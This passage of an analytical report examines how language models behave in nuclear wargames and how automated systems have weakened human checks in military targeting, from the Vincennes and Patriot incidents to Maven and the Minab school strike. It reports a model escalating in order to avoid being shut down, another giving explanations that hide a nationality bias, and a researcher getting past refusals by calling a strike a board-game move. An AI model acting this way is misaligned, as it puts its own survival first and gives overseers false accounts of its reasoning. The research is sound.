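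Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. It chose a final warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725), which it described as "controlled", in the other. The program then raised both choices to all-out war (1000). Any accident at 950 leads to all-out war, so GPT-5.2's final warning carried a 5% to 15% chance of that outcome. Real crises also carry a risk of accidents, as Maultsby's flight showed in 1962. But accidents in Payne's simulation always make things worse, whereas a blocked stairway on the submarine B-59 may have helped to prevent a nuclear attack.

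### The same question, five times

Single questions are less realistic than a long game, but researchers can ask far more of them. Jensen and colleagues work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some scenarios. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

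In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat. Nuclear use was recommended in less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

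All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% and Gemini on 13%.

If a model used as an adviser recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time on a particular question, two officers who each ask it once will get conflicting advice 32% of the time. An official who wants support for a threat has a 67% chance of getting it at least once by asking five times. If the briefing includes only that answer, the president can't tell that the model usually doesn't recommend a threat.

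Human advisers also change their minds, as McNamara did during the Cuban missile crisis, but he did so after days of argument, and colleagues could ask him why. A language model can give a different answer a minute later without any new information.

Some of this inconsistency comes from the settings. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, so a lower setting would probably have produced more agreement. But if a model is split 60–40 between two options, a low temperature will tend to show the more likely one every time, and an officer may mistake a close call for a confident recommendation. It would be safer to run the question many times and report the split.

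Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals random variation but not a mistake it makes every time. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, giving the same answer all five times on 72% of prompts, and it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%). Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeated runs but cautions that they would not show that a model is ready to inform national security decisions.

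The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, because Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But American analysts might also use a model to predict what North Korea will do. If the model predicts nuclear threats too readily, it could raise their estimate of the danger before any alarm sounds, and that estimate largely determines how seriously they should take an alarm.

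Jensen and colleagues also tested more alarming wording, adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. With these additions, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options only 4.2 percentage points more often. Alarming wording alone may therefore not explain its change in Payne's deadline games, where it also faced a final turn and a winner-takes-all score.

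### Can a better prompt restrain a model?

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalation is premature, because simple changes can reduce escalation. They ran a version of the game by Rivera and colleagues ten times per condition with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Scores for actions ranged from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
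|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction, which was fewer than 50 words long, eliminated nuclear attacks. They were already rare without it, with an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per country, or about six across all ten runs.

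Anyone who uses a model for planning can easily apply these useful results. But they come from one small model, and Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims. Escalation still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly. The bigger problem is that if 50 words can make a model more cautious, other words can probably make it more aggressive. A staff that wants to look tough could write those words, and the official who reads the model's advice might never see them.

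*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how small such a change can be. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The models read that their leaders expected to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. A launch guaranteed victory in every version, but in one the nuclear-armed country would have won anyway, so the attack was pointless.

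In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. When the two countries were level, the rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. When its country would otherwise lose, the language made little difference (97% against 90%). In Japanese, the model often brought up the moral consequences of launching, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing connects nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, though nobody outside the companies can check this against the training data.

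Touchent told Claude which language to reason in, to test whether the language of the question or of the reasoning mattered more. When the question was in English, Claude launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and in 37% if told to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about language, it had launched in 40% of English runs, so telling it to write out its analysis in English more than doubled the rate.

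Prompting a model in Japanese does not reliably prevent a launch. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched pointlessly in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese ones, but in all of the French and Portuguese ones. If allied governments consulted the same model in their own languages during a crisis, it might recommend a strike to the French government but not to the Japanese one.

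### Do the games invite escalation?

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended games | Reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher in all 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation questions | Less than 2% of answers |
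| Touchent, final round with no possible retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns and so about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. A model that almost always avoids nuclear weapons when asked single questions could therefore look dangerous in a long game.

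The rest of the escalation probably comes from the goals, the scoring and the story. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers. In the first, the models set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered.

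Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' failure to de-escalate to the texts they learn from. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing them. The training texts include those statements but not the private discussions in which officials express their doubts.

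Neither the training texts nor the games' goals and rules can explain the results alone. The models in League and Dawson's first two games avoided war, though they had presumably learned from much the same texts as the models in Payne's games. Goals and rules can't explain why Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in Payne's open-ended games, where they had the same instructions. Payne makes this point in defence of his design, and it is a good reply to the claim that the story determined everything. But it doesn't show that the overall rate of nuclear use would be similar in another game, so his comparisons between models are more reliable than the 95% rate he found.

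When Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. The launch rates therefore only show what models do when they have reason to think nothing real is at stake. A model connected to a real command system might refuse, or its operators might get round the refusal as Touchent did.

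### No human players

Payne's study had no human players, so it can't support the claim in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to compare with their models' answers. *Human vs. Machine* compared models with experts, but without nuclear options.

People might act much as the models did in Payne's game. League and Dawson point out that wargames push human players to act more than real life does. Officers who knew that nobody would die, and that territory decided the winner, might also order a tactical nuclear strike on the last turn. The record of nuclear restraint since 1945 is not a fair comparison, because governments were not playing a game scored on territory. Payne has published his program, so researchers could have pairs of officers play the same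 scenarios. The models reached tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games, which would look unremarkable if the officers did so in 18 but dangerous if they did so in three.

### If nobody plans to let a model decide

Language models can influence a nuclear decision long before anyone makes it, even if they are never allowed to make it themselves. Many people dismiss these studies because no government intends to let a model order a nuclear attack. Payne agrees that nobody proposes this, and most nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control. But models are already used in research on nuclear policy. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, had GPT-5.1 simulate each of several nuclear scenarios 100 times for a study of nuclear posture. An official who reads such a study may absorb the model's assumptions without ever using a model. Slovic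 and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that current systems could worsen human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

This is a good reason to study the advice that models give, but most of these tests give a model the leader's role and carry out whatever it chooses. In practice, a recommendation would pass through officers who might reject it, or might trust it too much, as many of Tao's participants did. A more useful experiment would give real model output to people under time pressure and compare their decisions with those of people who received no model output. It could also show whether users become more aggressive when a model often recommends threats, or just stop trusting it.

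Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame that relies on language models should inform military planning, policy or a crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for that use. Until then, Matlin would use such games only to look for faults in models that might influence decisions. This restriction seems right for crisis advice, but it may be too strict for early brainstorming if human analysts judge the ideas and nobody treats 100 simulated wars as a forecast.

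### Newer models

Newer versions have replaced the models Payne tested, as he expected. Fitoussi (2026) informally tested some of the newer models in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, a blog post from November 2026. The test doesn't repeat Payne's game, and most of its situations don't involve nuclear weapons.

In one scenario, an AI manages a crisis after a minor naval incident. It can protest or escalate, and escalating raises the risk of war to 10%. All five models protested every time. Fitoussi then added to the scenario that parliament would permanently shut the AI down if it de-escalated again. Four models still almost always de-escalated, but Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs. A test that covered only the enemy would not reveal this risk.

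In another situation, a country could save 1,000 of its own civilians by destroying an enemy missile battery, but the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when it would kill American civilians, and in 27 of 32 when it would kill Chinese or Iranian civilians. Its explanations gave general moral arguments, such as proportionality or the wrongness of deliberate killing, and never mentioned nationality. An officer who read one of these explanations could not tell from it that nationality had changed the decision.

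The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker form of it. Even models from the same company and generation can therefore give different advice. An armed force that tested one model and then installed an update would need to repeat its tests.

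## What automated systems have done to human checks outside nuclear command

Armed forces have used automated systems for decades in combat, where, unlike in a simulated crisis, accepting bad advice can kill people. Official inquiries have examined some of the worst mistakes that followed. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner even though the ship's own radar was tracking it correctly. In 2003 American missile crews made the opposite mistake, shooting down friendly aircraft because they trusted a computer that had wrongly classified the planes as enemy missiles.

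### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, an air defence system that combines a long-range radar with computers to track many aircraft at once. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry for the defence secretary. His review, printed in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but the crew told their captain,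 William Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and was descending.

Two mix-ups explain much of this. Soon after take-off, an operator picked up a military identification code and assumed it came from the airliner. He had pointed his equipment at the airfield and had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner, so the code probably came from a fighter on the ground. The second mix-up, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), arose because the Aegis computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. In 1988 Crowe had found no satisfactory explanation for the report that the airliner was descending. Three other crew members had supported the report, but he could not tell whether they had reached that view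 independently.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Crowe's account contradicts this, because Aegis was "never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. The crew misread correct data, which needs a different remedy from rejecting a correct identification. Crowe recommended better displays, including one that showed the captain directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

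Crowe also argued that neither mistake was decisive. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. The report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. Crowe concluded that "there was no other prudent or responsible course".

David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He had also heard that it was an F-14, but he saw a steady climb and no radar signals typical of a fighter, and the pilot did not react when Carlson pointed a missile radar at him. The judgment was easier for Carlson because he was not in a gun battle at the time. He did not tell Rogers, because he assumed that the more advanced Aegis system gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

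Rogers had little time partly because of where he had taken his ship. Long-range radar gives a crew more warning only if threats start far away, and Crowe noted that Aegis could not make up for how close the airfield was. Cox adds that Rogers had left his assigned station and entered Iranian waters against standing orders, after his helicopter reported that it was under fire.

The crew also expected an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of something unusual around the 4 July holiday. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

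### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On the night of 22 March, one battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found a chain of small failures. The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight path and by whether they answered an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without a cockpit warning. The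 battery could not check for the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft also used, because nobody had loaded it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

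Another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared these errors with the system's successes. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and stopped at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month. Roughly one sortie in 20,000 ended in a mistaken Patriot attack, but two of the eleven engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. As with nuclear warning, real attacks were so rare that even a very low error rate made false alarms a large share of all alarms.

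The Board thought the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, when crews would have no time to examine each object, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving the operators more control. In a heavy attack, however, this would slow the crews and let more missiles through.

No general instruction to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have prevented both accidents. Closer attention to the radar's altitude reading might have saved the airliner, but more trust in the Patriot computer would not have saved the Tornado. In both cases, people who could have corrected the mistake were on another ship or at a battalion headquarters.

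### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, automatic trading programs interacted faster than people could follow. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points in several minutes and then quickly rebounded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. Staff of the two federal agencies overseeing the stock and futures markets investigated the causes (Commodity Futures Trading Commission, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

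FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the regulators' findings. A fund manager was using a program to sell a large number of E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. It sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. The program set its pace by the trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded about 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This raised the trading volume, so the first program kept selling quickly even though few traders were buying contracts to hold.

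Nothing had to malfunction for this to happen. The high-frequency programs behaved much as they had on the three previous days. Testing each program separately might have revealed no fault.

Two armed forces could create a similar loop. Suppose one side's drones move closer to any radar that switches on, and the other side's radars switch on whenever a drone comes closer. Each rule seems sensible alone, but together they could bring a drone within firing range before an officer on either side noticed a pattern.

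At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the original program went on selling until 2:51. The pause broke the loop, although it was too short for managers to discuss anything. The larger, market-wide halts did not take effect, according to passages from the official report quoted by Benzinga.

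### Why armies have no trading halt

American exchanges now use two main kinds of halt. The first stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. The same happens at 13%, and at 20% the markets close for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The second kind applies to single shares and uses limits based on the average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5% above or below that average. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

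These halts work because an exchange can stop all traders at once. The trigger is a public number that nobody disputes, and a trader who wants to continue has nowhere else to trade. Exchanges can also cancel some bad trades afterwards.

Rival armed forces have no such referee, so each side would have to stop its own weapons and trust the other to do the same. The losing side could use the pause to reload or move its launchers, and the winning side would have little reason to agree to it. They would also need a trigger that both could observe, and wars have no equivalent of a share index. If the trigger were public, an attacker could stay just below it. Missile strikes, unlike trades, also cannot be cancelled afterwards.

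The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation.

A state could build one kind of firebreak into its targeting software without waiting for an agreement. The software would block any strike plan that included a missile-warning radar or a nuclear command post until a named senior officer approved it. This would reduce the state's own mistakes even if its rival never knew about it. But it would depend on an accurate list of protected sites, and the war with Iran has shown that an entry on a target list can stay wrong for a long time.

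### Twenty seconds in Gaza?

Aegis and Patriot crews had to decide whether to fire at an approaching object. Newer systems help armed forces choose what to attack. Kahn and colleagues describe how the Israeli military used two decision support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants.

Accounts differ on how carefully officers checked the people Lavender marked. Early reports, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli officers, claimed that reviewers had only seconds for each person, about 20 in the best-known account. The Israeli military replied that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong about the review time, and that the strikes reflected how much confidence commanders required before attacking. Their evidence is a single later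 news report, which doesn't settle the matter.

Both explanations could be partly right. A commander who accepts weaker evidence gets a longer list of names, and unless he also adds staff, each reviewer has less time per name. One officer can review 180 names an hour at 20 seconds each, but only six at ten minutes each. Twenty seconds might be enough to see that a record refers to a man, but not to find out that he has given his phone to a cousin. More time would not help much if the reviewer had only the record the software had used.

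### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said they had used it to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Maven as a program that combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports, and lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Maven can suggest targets, rank ways to attack them and work out details such as fuel and munitions. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it. The article's sources say that AI mostly helps with unidentified or moving targets. The Decoder,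 citing earlier reports, describes a larger role for AI, in which Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is unclear how many of these were new, because "suggested" could also mean that the program ranked sites already on a list.

Albergotti, like Kahn and colleagues, reports that Maven cut work from hours or days to minutes. Before the war, a US Army corps had used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of the main American cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues write that the corps also cut its targeting time by a factor of 100. That is about the ratio between the two staffs, so the figure may describe the saving in people instead.

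American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and thousands during the war. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds. Each target could have had more than 86 seconds of review, because planners had prepared many of them years earlier and several teams could work at the same time. But any office that had to check every target would have had to keep up with that pace.

Information about Maven's accuracy is old and limited. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited in a March 2026 article in Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, while human analysts identified 84%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures cover the recognition of objects in images, and the system has probably changed since. They also have little bearing on the war's best-known mistake, which concerned a building whose location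 had not changed.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) counts at least 157 dead, including 26 staff members.

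The best-supported finding is that the target data were out of date. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike and that old data might have caused the mistake. The Washington Post (2026) also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. In September Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises that investigation. The school apparently had walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the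 changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

Human review failed more than once. Albergotti's sources said the compound was a "deliberate" target, meaning that staff had chosen it in advance. Military lawyers examine the list of such targets, and reviewers normally check them again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If reviewers notice anything odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has established whether anyone did. Without newer images, a reviewer had little reason to doubt the entry, though an internet search could have revealed the school.

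According to Erfan's summary, the Pentagon had also cut its staff for protecting civilians by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. One person could not have properly checked every target at the pace of the first day.

The role of AI is much less certain. In March, Albergotti's unnamed sources blamed people, not AI. In Bloomberg's later account, investigators listed too much reliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside old intelligence and the staff cuts. Some personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent data, and it did not. Erfan's headline overstates this account by presenting reliance on AI as the whole explanation. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it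 added a function to look for problems that human reviewers had missed.

In July, three people gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the platform gave a general warning about old data but nothing specific about the school, or if the two reports concern different programs. If officials bypassed a correct warning, better software would not have helped unless they were willing to act on it, but staff needed to know the software's limits if they relied on a check it did not perform.

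The public evidence doesn't show that an AI system proposed the school as a target, or that Claude handled any document about it. It also doesn't show whether more time on the last day would have exposed the error. The bad entry had been there for about nine years, so a lack of time that day can't be the main reason nobody corrected it, but speed probably made a last-minute correction less likely. If 1% of the entries on a list were wrong, a plan to strike 1,000 targets from it would include ten errors. Reviewers who caught 90% of them would miss one, while reviewers with time to catch only half would miss five.

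Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Only the Pentagon's findings could settle most of the open questions. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was still no final accounting, and lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months.

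### From a conventional war to a nuclear one

Iran has no nuclear weapons, but in a war between nuclear-armed states, a similar error on a target list could start inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a step towards nuclear war without meaning to.

Suppose a target database lists a base as an ordinary missile garrison, while an analyst's note about the nuclear warheads there is stored in a separate system. The attacker thinks it is destroying conventional missiles. The defender sees part of its nuclear force disappear and cannot know that the attacker was unaware of the warheads. Some missiles can carry either kind of warhead, so even an accurate photograph of a launcher might not show whether its missile is nuclear.

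Radars and command posts create the same problem. A radar that guides conventional air defences may also provide nuclear warning, and a headquarters may send orders to both kinds of forces. An attacker could have good conventional reasons to destroy them, but the attack would look to the defender like preparation for a nuclear first strike. The defender would also have fewer working sensors just when it most needed to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

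Speed adds to the danger because many such strikes can happen before either government understands their combined effect. If a defender lost one radar at a time over several weeks, it could complain, and the attacker could explain or stop. If software let the attacker plan a thousand strikes for the first day, the targets might include five warning radars without any planner having considered what losing all five would mean to the other side. Each strike could still pass its own legal and military review. The same software could also count the warning radars on the target list and alert a commander, if someone had marked which sites mattered.

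A fake video of a leader ordering an attack, or of a burning nuclear base, could also worsen a crisis by spreading before anyone had checked it. Governments have their own satellites and sensors, so a fake alone is unlikely to cause a nuclear launch. More plausibly, it could make an attack seem likely just before an ambiguous alarm, or anger the public and make it harder for a leader to wait. Governments can also dismiss real evidence. After Minab, President Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, although an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. In a war between two nuclear powers, the victim might take a false denial as proof that the attack was deliberate.

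### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days in May 2025 with aircraft, missiles and many drones. The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting plans could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. It states in one sentence that India launched such an attack during this war.

The sentence comes without evidence. It would be true only if India had attacked a nuclear-related site with autonomous weapons and used AI to plan the targeting. There is some support for the claim that India attacked a nuclear-related site. India struck Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rumours also spread that it had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. India denied this, and the International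 Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no release of radiation from any nuclear facility in Pakistan.

The rest remains unverified. News reports attributed the strikes on air bases mainly to cruise missiles, which normally fly to targets people have chosen. Both sides also used drones that circle over an area before diving on a target, but no public evidence shows that such a drone attacked a nuclear site on its own.

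The strike on Nur Khan would have been dangerous however the weapon was guided. The base houses military transport aircraft, which gave India a conventional reason to attack it, but it is also near Pakistan's nuclear command. A Pakistani officer who heard the explosions could not tell from them whether India wanted to destroy the aircraft or threaten the nuclear command.

False images also spread during the fighting. In one fake video, a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. There is no good evidence that the video changed a government's decision, but it shows that a fake can reach a national audience during a four-day war.

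### Review time and the nuclear decision

The table compares how long people had with what they would have needed to find the mistake.

| Case | Time available | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Less than five minutes | The ship's own altitude data; the opinion of the captain of the Sides |
| Patriot and Tornado | About one minute | A short wait; the second identification code; the wider air picture |
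| Flash crash | Seconds | An automatic pause |
| Gaza | Disputed | Evidence from outside the software's own records |
| Minab | About nine years on the list, and normally a final review of one or two days | A recent satellite image, the analyst's note or an internet search |

More time would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer's classification would have changed by itself. It might have saved the airliner if someone had rechecked the altitude. At Minab, the error went uncorrected for years because the person who knew about the school had no connection to the people who used the list. Review time is useful when a reviewer has different evidence to look at and the authority to stop the strike. A very short review can leave too little time to examine the evidence or stop the strike, even if the evidence exists.

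Agahi presents Minab as a warning about AI in nuclear early warning, because it shows the danger of not verifying the intelligence beneath a machine's assessment. That is a fair point about old data. Even so, wartime targeting is a poor guide to how a nuclear launch decision would go wrong. This is especially true of *dynamic* targeting, in which staff attack moving or newly discovered targets during an operation. (Minab, as a deliberate target, was not an example of it.)

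An officer in dynamic targeting may face dozens of decisions in a shift. Many of the objects on the screen are enemy weapons, and staff can often see afterwards what a strike hit and use the results to correct the software or their own habits. Every past alarm of a nuclear missile attack has been false, and a president deciding whether to launch on warning would probably face the choice once, with no earlier case to learn from.

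The risks of waiting also differ. If an officer waits ten minutes, a mobile launcher may drive away and fire at someone that afternoon, so software that shortens the work can save lives. A nuclear-armed state with survivable forces risks much less by waiting, and a mistake would be far worse. A procedure that rightly accepts a few errors in exchange for speed when targeting a mobile launcher would be wrong for that state's nuclear decisions.

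Minab resembles the targeting part of nuclear planning. Nuclear war plans also contain targets that staff chose long in advance, and a president with a few minutes to decide can't check whether each one is still correct. The Patriot crew's situation is closest to the warning decision itself. They had a minute to judge an apparent attack on themselves, with a confident classification and no second source to check it against.

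## What nuclear-armed states have built and promised

Most public information about AI near nuclear command concerns the United States and comes from contracts, plans and general statements. As Agahi describes, American early-warning systems already use partly automated methods to detect and track possible missile launches, and people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile.

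Fewer false tracks would give crews more time for serious ones. But the software could discard a real missile, especially an unfamiliar type. A hypersonic glider spends most of its flight far lower than an ordinary long-range missile, so a program trained only on ordinary missiles might reject it. Keeping the discarded tracks on a second screen would reduce this risk, but checking them would use up some of the time the software saved.

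By September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, had announced a broader plan to develop technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. This would be closer to the fused assessment that worries Lin, and its safety would depend partly on whether officers could still see the separate feeds. Agahi also suggests using AI to compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, and to spot readings that point to a faulty sensor. That might prevent some false alarms, but it probably would not have prevented the one in June 1980, when the sensors were working and the fault was in a communications computer.

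Strategic Command's statements sound more dramatic. In October 2024 its commander said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". In March 2026 his successor, Richard Correll, told a congressional committee that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) treats both statements as signs of serious risk.

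Correll's statement is weak evidence that AI now assesses possible attacks. He described an "AI-first" workforce and the analysis of large data streams, which could mean that staff officers use AI to sort reports. Three months later, Scharre and Depp gave cybersecurity for NC3 as their example of continuing nuclear work. Software that looks for intruders on a warning network doesn't assess whether a warning is real, but it could still cause trouble in a crisis if it disconnected a healthy computer it had wrongly flagged as hacked.

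Kimball also reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. An enemy who hacked a shared system to weaken conventional forces might then seem to be attacking the nuclear ones. Vaddi says in ChinaTalk that no American nuclear delivery system can currently strike autonomously.

### Russia, China and the others

Russia has published general statements about human control but little about the software in its command system. Its best-known automated system, Perimeter, predates modern machine learning. McGuire mentions American concern about accidents with Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. Radio barely works under water, so whoever approved its launch might be unable to call it back.

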